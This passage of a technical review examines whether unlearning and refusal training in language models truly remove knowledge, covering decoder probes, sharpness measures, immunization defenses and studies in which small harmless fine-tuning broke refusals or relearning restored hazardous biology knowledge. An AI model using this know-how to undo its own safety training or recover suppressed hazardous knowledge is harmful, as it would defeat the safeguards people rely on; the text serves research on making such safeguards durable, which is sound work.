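Language models are harder to probe because the forgotten material consists of sentences rather than labels. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear probe with a decoder that generates an answer. They attached a decoder to each layer of an unlearned model and initialized it as a copy of the model's output layer. They then trained each decoder on 80 percent of the forget set's questions and answers and tested it on the other 20 percent.

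On MUSE's news articles, several unlearned models had almost stopped reproducing the text word for word, but the decoders recovered a good deal of it from several layers. A model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 when asked what year a television presenter had hosted a certain party, while the decoder three layers from the end gave the right year, 2005. The results were similar on TOFU's invented authors and on WMDP's biology questions, reworded to need a written answer. RMU had looked effective under linear probes for multiple-choice answers, but the decoders recovered more from it than from the other methods tested.

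Reisizadeh and colleagues explain this with a direction $v$ in the activations that has no effect on the output probabilities. If moving the activations along $v$ adds the same amount to every token's score, the probabilities don't change. A model can therefore store any amount of information along $v$ without revealing it in its answers. This proves that a model with clean outputs can still have its knowledge intact, but not that unlearning produces such a model, which the decoders are meant to test.

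As with relearning, training a decoder might add the knowledge it is supposed to detect. An output layer in Llama 2 7B has about 131 million weights, so a decoder of that size can learn a lot from its training data. If the training and test sets both include questions about the same invented author, the training questions may help the decoder answer the test questions. The main comparison is also with the original model rather than with one that never learned the material, so some of the recovered answers could be good guesses.

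Rupa and Andy started with a small transformer that had memorized nine artificial secrets, then trained it to imitate the outputs of a similar reference model that had never seen them. The probability of reciting a secret dropped from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, with almost no loss of general ability. But their probe was right 92 percent of the time on this model and at most 66 percent on the reference model, so matching the outputs did not make the hidden layers match. Their result on Pythia-70M is weaker. Probes on four unlearned versions scored between 0.86 and 0.93, but with shuffled labels, the best score over five layers reached 0.93 about one time in twenty.

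### Erasing what the probe finds

Several groups have tried to train this information out of the hidden layers. Gao and colleagues tied each class's output weights to its average activations, so that changing the last layer alone could no longer make the model fail on a class. This made forgetting harder, and after random relabeling the modified classifier still recognized 81 percent of the pictures in CIFAR-10's forgotten class. The best result came from UNSIR, which uses specially trained noise to damage the model's performance on the forgotten class and then repairs its performance on the others. On the forgotten class, output accuracy fell to 13 percent and probe accuracy to 31 percent, while accuracy on the other classes was 92 percent.

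Gao and colleagues count a probe score below the reference model's as an improvement. If the aim is to match the reference model's 77 percent, a score of 31 percent is too low, and the method must also have destroyed general features that the class shared with other classes.

For language models, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a method called PARS, which trains the model against its own decoders:

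$$\min_\theta\;\Big[L_f(\theta)+\alpha L_r(\theta)-\beta\,L_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the forgetting and retaining objectives, $\phi^*(\theta)$ are the best decoders for the current model, and $L_p$ is their average loss on the forget set. Training rewards the model for making even the best decoders fail.

The improvement was limited. On MUSE, after 75 steps of relearning, word-for-word recall was 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The PARS score is 35 percent lower, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61 percent. On TOFU, PARS and ordinary NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning. With 64 answers sampled per TOFU question instead of one, the leakage score was 73.7 for PARS and 84.3 for the original model. Much of the knowledge could therefore still be recovered from the model's normal output.

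Rupa and Andy use a narrower method, which penalizes the difference between memorized passages and their paraphrases only along the probe's direction, and finds that direction again every few steps as the model changes. On Pythia-70M, it made the passages much harder to recite, with a modest loss of general ability. A new probe on the deepest layer then had zero accuracy. The training had flipped the signal instead of removing it, since a probe that finds nothing should be right about half the time, and reversing this probe's predictions made it right every time. Because zero accuracy can be mistaken for complete erasure, Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with shuffled labels scored in the same way.

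Their method also protected only the last token's activations, which it targeted. A probe that averaged the activations over all tokens still scored up to 0.96. When they extended the training to these averages, a new linear probe's score fell to 0.55 in the third layer, close to chance. A nonlinear classifier still reached 0.79 in the middle layers, and the score was back at 0.93 in the deepest layer.

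## Measuring sharpness and what it says about relearning

Sharpness is how fast a given loss rises when a model's weights move a little. Further training moves the weights, so researchers might be able to use sharpness to estimate, without running that training, how easily it would bring back a suppressed behavior. But different measures of sharpness can disagree, and what a flat landscape implies depends on which loss is flat. Most of the evidence on relearning concerns refusal training in language models, while most of the evidence on generalization comes from image classifiers.

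### Five measures and how to estimate them

The most common measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives. It gives the curvature in the steepest direction:

$$\lambda_{\max}=\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}v^{\top}Hv.$$

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 64 billion billion entries, so nobody can store it. One can still multiply it by a vector, using two gradients:

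$$Hv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\varepsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Power iteration starts with a random $v$, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats until $v$ settles on the steepest direction. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods can need hundreds of repetitions and may not converge. Computing $Hv$ exactly also requires second derivatives, which the fast attention software in modern language models usually doesn't support. Most studies have therefore used networks with only about 10 million weights.

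The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Its estimate uses vectors whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\operatorname{tr}(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[v^{\top}Hv\big].$$

Dividing the trace of the Hessian by the number of weights gives the average curvature, which can be low even when the loss curves sharply in one dangerous direction. If one direction in a million has curvature 100 and the rest are flat, the average is 0.0001.

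Curvature along a chosen direction $u$ of length 1 is much cheaper, because it needs only three loss values:

$$\kappa(u)=u^{\top}Hu\approx\frac{L(\theta+hu)-2L(\theta)+L(\theta-hu)}{h^2}.$$

With losses of 2.02, 2.00 and 2.01 at a spacing of $h=0.1$, the curvature is 3. If $h$ is too small, rounding errors in the weights and losses are larger than the difference being measured. As a related shortcut, Kalra and colleagues find the smallest learning rate $\eta_c$ at which the next training step would raise the loss, and report $2/\eta_c$ as the "critical sharpness". This takes five or six loss evaluations, and they used it to show that curvature keeps growing during training in language models with up to 7 billion weights.

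Worst-case sharpness looks for the largest rise in loss within a radius $\rho$:

$$S_\rho=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta).$$

Worst-case sharpness is the largest increase in loss within a ball of radius $\rho$ around the model's weights. For small $\rho$, it is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ at a minimum of the loss, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. On a slope it is about $\rho\lVert g\rVert$, so it mostly measures the gradient $g$. This matters for models unlearned by gradient ascent, which stop partway up a slope. Sharpness is usually estimated by taking steps that increase the loss within the ball, and *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023) found that 20 steps were typically enough. Since the search may miss the worst point, the estimate is a lower bound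 on the true sharpness.

The last measure comes from the Fisher information matrix,

$$F=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\Big].$$

A small change $\delta$ to the weights changes the model's output distribution by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. In a large model, researchers usually estimate $F$ for one block of weights at a time from a sample of gradients. The matrix of dot products between $K$ sampled gradients has only $K^2$ entries but the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, as the full estimated matrix. Many studies use an "empirical" Fisher matrix, which uses fixed target answers instead of answers sampled from the model. It is simpler to compute but measures something different.

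### Rescaling changes sharpness without changing behavior

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling a network's layers, which can inflate weight distance without affecting the outputs, also changes most measures of sharpness. Their argument uses the rectifier, a common activation function that outputs $\max(0,z)$. Multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$, so multiplying one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the next layer's by $\alpha$ cancels out. The Hessian becomes

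$$H(\alpha\theta_1,\alpha^{-1}\theta_2)=D\,H(\theta_1,\theta_2)\,D,\qquad D=\begin{bmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{bmatrix}.$$

A network with two weights shows how much sharpness can differ between networks that compute the same function. Let its output be $w_2\max(0,w_1x)$, and train it to output 1 when $x=1$, with loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. At a minimum, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1, yet the two networks give the same output for every input. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix change in the same way.

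Dinh and colleagues prove that, in rectifier networks, almost any minimum has an equivalent that computes the same function but whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. If flatness instead means the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, every minimum is infinitely flat. Flatness alone therefore can't explain why some networks handle new data better than others. Among the minima that training finds, flatter ones could still do better on new data, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge earlier experiments in which they did.

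One reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets large weights move further than small ones:

$$S^{\text{adaptive}}_\rho=\max_{\lVert\delta/|w|\rVert\le\rho}L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

For a small radius, this replaces each Hessian entry $H_{ij}$ with $H_{ij}|w_i||w_j|$, and both versions of the two-weight network then have a top eigenvalue of 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this handles the main rescalings in modern image classifiers. Transformers also allow changes that mix weights, such as multiplying the query matrix in an attention layer by any invertible matrix and canceling the effect in the key matrix. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers has to account for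 these symmetries.

A classifier can also appear flatter just because its predictions are more confident. Once it gets every training example right, multiplying its final scores by a constant greater than one lowers both the loss and the sharpness without changing any prediction.

The dependence of sharpness on scale has some real effect on relearning. Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, so the two-weight network is stable at rates up to 1 in one version and only 0.02 in the other. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) describes a defense that changes the weights to inflate the curvature while leaving the model's behavior intact. Ordinary optimizers must then take steps too small to be useful, so the model relearns slowly even though it has lost nothing. The paper also proves that an attacker can undo a broad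 class of such defenses with overhead that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

### What later tests found about generalization

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts performance on new data. Among 56 vision transformers with error rates from 21.8 to 37.2 percent on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same sentence-comparison task with different random seeds. Their performance on unfamiliar kinds of sentence varied widely, but the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

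Among 200 small image classifiers (ResNets trained on CIFAR-10), sharper models tended to have higher error than flatter ones trained with the same data augmentation. Across all the models, the correlation between sharpness and error was weak, at 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness tracked the learning rate more consistently, with higher rates giving flatter models. If one suppressed model is flatter than another, the reason may therefore be only that its developer used a higher learning rate.

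### Choosing a loss, a direction and a radius

Sharpness, like a basin, is defined for a particular loss. A model keeps refusing after a small weight change if its refusal loss is flat, and it learns to comply slowly if its loss on harmful answers is flat. A model can have one property without the other. Suppose a small weight change raises the log-probability of a complete harmful answer from −20 to −10. The loss on that answer has halved, but its probability is still below 0.005 percent, so the refusal loss looks flat in a direction where the model is quickly getting closer to complying.

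The trace of the Hessian reflects the average curvature over random directions, and the top eigenvalue gives the curvature in the sharpest direction. Curvature along fine-tuning directions usually falls between the two. Curvature along the update from a particular dataset is more relevant for relearning, but measuring it requires choosing the dataset.

The radius over which sharpness is measured matters because the Hessian describes the loss only very close to the current weights and doesn't show where a basin ends. A sensible radius is the distance the expected fine-tuning would move the weights. For example, harmful fine-tuning moved Qwen2.5 7B by 0.071.

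### Relearning in a one-dimensional bowl

A simple calculation shows why curvature can matter more than distance. Let $x$ be a model's distance from the minimum of the harmful-answer loss, and let that loss be $L(x)=\tfrac12\lambda x^2$. With step size $\eta$, each step of gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x_t.$$

To get from distance $D$ to within $r$ of the minimum takes

$$t=\frac{\ln(D/r)}{-\ln(1-\eta\lambda)}$$

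steps, rounded up. The table uses $\eta=0.1$ and $r=0.1$.

| Curvature | Steps from distance 1 | Steps from distance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 299 |

With curvature 1, doubling the distance adds only 7 steps, but making the bowl ten times flatter multiplies the number of steps by about ten. The flatter bowl also has a lower loss at the same distance, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because in each bowl the number of steps depends only on the ratio $D/r$. Reducing the loss from 0.5 to 0.005 also takes 22 steps in the sharper bowl and 230 in the flatter one.

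The calculation assumes a fixed step size, but the person doing the fine-tuning can choose a larger one. With curvature 0.1, a step size of 10 reaches the minimum in a single step, so flatness alone offers no protection in one dimension. With more dimensions, the sharpest direction limits the step size. If a second direction has curvature 10, the step size has to stay below 0.2, and progress along the flat direction again takes more than 100 steps. Optimizers such as Adam partly avoid this limit by adjusting the step for each weight separately.

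Real training also uses noisy gradients, and its loss surface is not bowl-shaped. A suppressed model may start on a plateau or near a cliff, and many different weight settings may produce the harmful answer. The behavior can return long before the loss reaches its minimum, because complying only has to become more likely than refusing. The formula applies equally to a model that never had the behavior.

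### Making compliance slow to learn

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, proposed using the mismatch between sharp and flat directions as a defense. The condition number is $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. For a bowl-shaped loss with minimum $\theta^*$ and a step size of $1/\sigma_{\max}$,

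$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\lVert\theta_0-\theta^*\rVert^2.$$

A large $\kappa$ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object that the right-hand side is only an upper limit, so training may still be fast. For example, if the model starts far from the minimum only along a sharp direction, it reaches the minimum quickly whatever the condition number. They also derive a lower limit, which shows that progress is reliably slow when the condition number is large and the gradients of the harmful loss are small.

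A model can have a small gradient and still be far from complying. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the remaining loss can be as large as $\lVert g\rVert^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$, which is 50 for a gradient of length $\lVert g\rVert = 0.1$ and a smallest curvature of $\sigma_{\min} = 0.0001$.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests while adding two penalties. The gradient penalty discourages any drop in the harmful loss after a small step of harmful training. The curvature penalty raises that loss's condition number, the ratio of its largest to smallest curvature. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, of which 80 percent were school mathematics and 20 percent were harmful. Afterwards, 23.9 percent of responses to malicious prompts were harmful when the model had been trained with neither penalty, 20.1 percent with the curvature penalty alone, 10.4 percent with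 the gradient penalty alone, and 3.7 percent with both. In this test, the slope of the harmful loss mattered more than its condition number.

The table compares the protection with RepNoise, an earlier defense, by the percentage of harmful responses after training on harmful examples alone.

| Passes over the harmful data | RepNoise | Nguyen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
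| 10 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

With five passes, a learning rate five times higher raised the method's rate from 1.0 to 34.3 percent, as the bowl calculation would suggest. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

They also applied it to unlearned knowledge. After Zephyr 7B had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO, three passes of relearning on the forget set raised its accuracy on WMDP from 26 to 51 percent. With the two penalties, accuracy stayed at 26 percent, about chance. Relearning on 60 examples brought accuracy to 63 percent without the penalties and 36 percent with them. This is strong evidence that the shape of the loss affects relearning speed. But because the penalties target how fast the model learns the material, a model trained with them could pass a short relearning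 test while still holding the knowledge.

### How 100 harmless examples changed refusal sharpness

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues measured the sharpness of refusals before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. They took two safety-trained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained them further to refuse, using either 256 or about 10,000 harmful prompts. The resulting models complied with none of the harmful requests on a standard benchmark. They then fine-tuned these models on 100 ordinary instruction-answer pairs from Alpaca, which took about 25 steps at their settings.

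For each block of weights $b$, they computed an empirical Fisher matrix,

$$\hat F_b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_ig_i^{\top},\qquad g_i=\nabla_{\theta_b}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful prompt and $y_i$ is a refusal. They took the top eigenvalue as the block's sharpness. Before the extra safety training, refusal sharpness was already concentrated in few directions. The top direction held 49 percent of the total over the 64 largest, compared with 27 percent for answers to science questions.

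The extra safety training lowered the top eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, most of the middle layers became even flatter, but the last layer's feed-forward output matrix became 11.2 times sharper. In a control experiment, a model trained on science questions received the same harmless fine-tuning, and the sharpness measured on its science answers rose by a factor of only 1.2 in the last layer.

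After 25 steps of harmless training, the Llama model trained on 10,000 extra refusals complied with 59.6 percent of harmful requests, and the one trained on 256 complied with 85.7 percent. Llama without any extra safety training went from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. So a hundredfold reduction in measured sharpness did not protect the refusals. Sets of 100 examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety still raised compliance above 50 percent.

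General ability also fell, but by less. Accuracy on MMLU dropped from 63 to 47 percent for the more heavily safety-trained Llama and from 74 to 69 percent for the corresponding Qwen model. The science control lost 13.5 points in Llama and 4.7 in Qwen.

Guo and colleagues explain the collapse as a routing failure, in which the inner layers still detect a harmful request but the last layers no longer turn that signal into a refusal. When they decoded each layer's activations with the model's output layer, the score for refusal words still rose in the later layers of the fine-tuned model, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended up higher. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the safe model's preference for refusing. This second result is weak evidence for a routing failure. Only a normalization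 step and the output layer come after those activations, so copying them carries over nearly everything the safe model computed, wherever in the network the change occurred.

Using the empirical Fisher matrix also affects the main result. In a model whose probability of refusing, $p$, depends on a single score, the empirical Fisher value with refusal as the fixed target is $(1-p)^2$, while the true value is $p(1-p)$. If training raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.95, the empirical value falls a hundredfold but the true value falls only about fivefold. If $p$ then drops to 0.05, the empirical value jumps to 0.90, while the true value is the same as at 0.95. Some of the flattening and later sharpening may therefore only reflect how well the model predicts refusals, especially since the prompts came from the data used for the extra safety training. That effect can't easily explain why the last layer sharpened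 while the middle layers flattened, so the location of the change is better supported than its size.

Refusals also came back easily. After the 100-example fine-tuning, 10 safety examples brought compliance back to zero, and after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Even without further training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one Llama model and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the other. Guo and colleagues infer that the fine-tuning had left the relevant representations intact. That is plausible, but a model that has written an apology tends to continue with a refusal regardless. Refusing may also be easy to learn from a few examples even without earlier safety training, so a base model would have been a useful control.

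The researchers also tried two gentler ways of fine-tuning, LoRA and ASAM. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. ASAM is a form of sharpness-aware training, which seeks weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Others have used sharpness-aware training to make unlearning last. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the models with 10,000 extra refusals complied with.

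| Fine-tuning method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 57.6 |
| ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 24.5 | 34.2 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

LoRA and ASAM both helped, but less with more data. Guo and colleagues attribute the benefit to lower sharpness near the output. However, LoRA did much better than ASAM, even though it restricts how the weights can change and doesn't directly seek flatness. ASAM flattened the loss on the harmless examples, which does not necessarily flatten the refusal loss. The methods also used different learning rates and batch sizes. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples cut Llama's MMLU accuracy to 28 percent, close to guessing, whereas LoRA left it at 63 percent, so some of LoRA's advantage may come from changing the model less.

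### Loss patterns on harmful text

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* presents other evidence that harmless fine-tuning leaves much of the original model in place. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and compared the loss on each test example before and after. On harmful requests, the two sets of losses had a correlation above 0.99 with LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning. On other text, including code, medical questions and Dolly itself, correlations ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. The preprint also reports lower correlations on harmful requests for a Mistral model (0.77) and Gemma 2 (0.80), which the published table leaves out.

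The researchers also mapped how a Llama model's loss varies as its weights move in two directions. By their measure of curvature patterns, fine-tuning changed the map for harmful requests by 1.5 percent and the map for ordinary instructions by 20.4 percent. The difference looks smaller in the losses themselves, which changed by an average of 0.39 on harmful requests and 0.54 on ordinary instructions.

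They conclude that fine-tuning moves safety behavior to a less influential region without erasing it. But a correlation shows only that the same examples remain relatively hard or easy for the model. With LoRA, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.4 to 25.5 percent in Llama 3.1 and from zero to 24.7 percent in Qwen2.5, but the correlations stayed above 0.99 and so did not reflect the failure of refusals.

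The losses on the harmful content are also suspiciously high. Llama 2's average loss before fine-tuning was 11.35, worse than the 10.4 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A fluent English request should have a much lower loss. Something other than the harmful content, such as formatting or padding, may dominate these losses, and that could produce a high correlation by itself.

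The restoration method built on this finding is more convincing than the correlation. It changes the weights in the direction

$$\Delta\theta=H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{forget}},$$

which raises the loss on harmful text mainly along directions where the retain loss is flat. In Llama 3.1 it cut harmful responses from 25.5 to 3.0 percent with little change in general ability. GradDiff raised the harmful loss much further, to 44.0 compared with 15.5, but 22.0 percent of responses were still harmful and the model lost much of its reasoning ability. A high loss on harmful text is therefore no guarantee of refusal.

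### From correlation to prediction

The case for predicting recovery from sharpness rests mainly on research into forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the small-step approximation, $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, to the distance and direction that fine-tuning moves the weights, and uses it to argue for training models into flatter regions. The same approximation describes how refusals erode when it is applied to the refusal loss, but it holds only for small moves. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the corresponding bound is useless once the weights have moved too far, though it still found a clear correlation between sharpness and forgetting in such a case.

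*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) comes closer to a prediction because it compares models by their sharpness before fine-tuning. Sharper checkpoints changed more per step, as they would have with a higher learning rate. But the sharper checkpoints had also received more pretraining, so something other than sharpness could explain the larger changes. In image classifiers, *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) reports that training takes more steps to escape a flat region than a sharp one at the same step size, as the bowl calculation implies.

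Guo and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about using these correlations to predict recovery. They found the sharp last layer after the refusals had failed, so the sharpness could be a result of the failure as easily as a cause. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the same models had looked unusually flat. A test of prediction would measure sharpness in many suppressed models, then fine-tune them all in the same way and check whether the ranking by sharpness matched the ranking by recovery. *Distance Is Not Enough* did this for weight distance and FRAG, but the studies of refusal sharpness did not.

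Kalra and colleagues' measure of how large a step along the update from one dataset would raise the loss on another would suit such a test. They used it to see when training on mathematics would push a model out of its pretrained basin. Learning rates below the threshold preserved general knowledge better, while higher rates gave better mathematics scores. An evaluator could instead measure how large a step along the update from harmless fine-tuning would raise the refusal loss. However, at a minimum of the refusal loss, even the smallest step raises it, which makes the critical sharpness infinite. Redefining the measure as the step at which the loss rises by a fixed amount, or at which the model starts to comply, would avoid this problem.

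## Explaining why unrelated training brings behaviors back

Harmless data can revive a behavior without containing any examples of it. Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers recovered forgotten pictures when trained on other pictures, and training on 100 ordinary instructions was enough to break a language model's refusals. Sharpness describes how easily further training could disturb a behavior, but it doesn't explain why the disturbance should lead back toward the original model. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which apply to different cases. The work on memory and facts concerns networks that forgot because of new training or random damage, not deliberate unlearning. The work on curvature mostly concerns refusals.

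### Relearning part of what a network forgot

The effect is older than language models. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) trained a small network to match 100 random ten-digit binary inputs to random ten-digit outputs. They then trained it on 5 new pairs, which damaged its memory of the old ones, and retrained it on some of the old pairs. Early in retraining, the network improved almost as much on the old pairs they left out as on the ones they included, even when they included only 10 of the 100. Since the pairs were random, the included ones contained no information about the others, so the missing information must have stayed in the weights.

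Their network had two weights on each connection, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decayed. This let it temporarily recover old memories without losing new ones. The effect doesn't depend on this design, and their analysis applies equally to ordinary weights. Each pair is stored across many connections, and practicing some pairs pushes all of those connections back toward their old values.

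For a network without hidden units whose weights have received random noise, Hinton and Plaut calculated how much an unpracticed pair should improve at the start of retraining, as a share of the improvement in a practiced one. If $k$ is the number of practiced pairs and $c$ is the average overlap between the weight changes that two pairs call for, the share is

$$\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}.$$

Random inputs made of zeros and ones have $c=0.25$. Retraining on 50 pairs then gives 94 percent, and retraining on 10 gives 77 percent. If the inputs don't overlap at all, $c$ is zero and nothing transfers. The benefit also shrinks as retraining continues.

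Harvey and Stone (1996), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, went further and retrained on none of the old material. They taught the same kind of network 100 random pairs, damaged its memory by training it on 5 new pairs, and then trained it on another 5 new pairs. In 241 of 380 runs (63 percent), performance on the original 100 improved after one pass over the last 5 pairs. When they damaged the network with random noise instead, performance improved in 65 percent of runs.

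Their explanation is geometric. Suppose the damage moved the weights a distance $r$ in a random direction, and the new task pulls them straight toward a point at distance $d$ from their original values. In a space of $n$ dimensions, a random displacement is nearly perpendicular to the direction of that point. Moving toward the point therefore undoes some of the displacement, and the weights at first get closer to their original values. This fails only if $d$ is around $r\sqrt n$ or more. The network had about 2,100 weights, so failures would become common only if the new solution were roughly 46 times as far from the original weights as the damaged weights were.

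By this argument, nearly every run should have improved, but only 63 percent did. Harvey and Stone attribute the gap to their simplifying assumptions, one of which seems especially doubtful. A network with many weights can solve a new task in many ways, so training moves toward a nearby solution and may leave most of the damage in place. The effect was also brief when training had caused the damage, with fewer than half the runs still ahead after the fifth pass. After random noise, more than half stayed ahead for all 50 passes. Harvey and Stone counted how many runs improved, not how much they improved. These results are weak support for the idea that arbitrary new training revives old behavior. The evidence is much stronger when the new training uses data that the original model had already learned.

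### A network with two weights

A small example shows when retraining on retained data helps bring back a suppressed behavior. The network's output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its original weights are $(1,1)$. With these weights, it outputs 1 on the retained input $(1,0)$ and $0.8+0.6=1.4$ on the suppressed input $(0.8,0.6)$.

| Stage | Weights | Retained output | Suppressed output |
|---|---|---|---|
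| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Displacement that damages both | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| After retraining on the retained input | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.1 |
| Displacement that spares the retained input | (1, −4/3) | 1 | 0 |
| After retraining on the retained input | (1, −4/3) | 1 | 0 |

With squared error, the gradient is the output error times the input, so training on $(1,0)$ can change only the first weight. After the displacement to $(0.2,0.5)$, this training restores the first weight to 1, and the suppressed output rises from 0.46 to 1.1 because it also depends on that weight. After the displacement to $(1,-4/3)$, the retained output is already correct, so the gradient is zero. The weights stay the same, and the suppressed output does not recover.

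In a larger linear network, let $v$ be the original weights minus the displaced ones, and let $P$ keep only the part of a vector that lies along the retained inputs. Retraining on the retained data to zero error changes the output for a suppressed input $x$ by

$$x^{\top}Pv.$$

Recovery requires that the suppressed input overlap with the retained ones and that the displacement have damaged the retained outputs. The size of the displacement alone doesn't determine whether the behavior recovers. Even a shift of 0.5 in the second weight, to $(1,0.5)$, leaves an error that training on the retained input never corrects.

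Shared damage doesn't guarantee recovery, because retraining can also make the suppressed output worse. At $(1.5,1/3)$ that output is already correct, at 1.4, and correcting the first weight lowers it to 1.0. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) shows the same geometry with one line of correct weights for each association. Retraining moves the weights to the nearest point on one line. If the lines aren't perpendicular, this also brings the weights closer to the other line from most starting points, but not all. *Free-Lunch Learning*, an earlier mathematical study of the effect, proves that recovery becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

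That result assumes that forgetting shifts the weights in random directions. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) prove that if forgetting instead shrinks every weight toward zero by the same factor, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average. The correction depends only on the targets of the relearned associations, which are unrelated to the other targets, so it acts as noise for the others. They confirmed this in simulations with 100 inputs and 100 associations, half of them relearned. Weight shrinkage could therefore be one reason why continued training with strong weight decay protected image classifiers against relearning, although those classifiers were neither linear nor trained on random labels.

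In this linear model, if an unlearning method left retained outputs undamaged, retraining on retained data would not bring the suppressed behavior back. Real networks are less predictable. RMU is designed to preserve other abilities, yet training on five retained examples restored most of a model's biology knowledge. RMU may have damaged retained outputs along with suppressed ones in ways that standard benchmarks missed. In deep networks, retained and suppressed inputs also share hidden layers, and a language model's loss on retained text never reaches zero, so training on that text can keep changing those layers.

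### Collapse and recovery on new facts alone

Hidden layers also allow a kind of recovery that needs no old data. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. For each attribute, such as employer, they randomly split the possible answers in half and gave one half to each group. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

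Recall of group A's facts collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. Group A never reappeared in the training data, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline.

They reproduced this in a two-layer network that stores each fact as a link between a key (the question) and a value (the answer). The key for fact $i$ is

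$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where every key shares the vector $\mu$ and $e_i$ is specific to the fact. A larger $\alpha$ means more similar keys. Questions about different people's employers, for example, have nearly the same wording. The first layer turns a key into a hidden state, a normalization step rescales the state to a fixed length, and the second layer turns it into a score for each answer.

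Learning a new fact moves the hidden state of every fact with a similar key. To a good approximation, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact moves at

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

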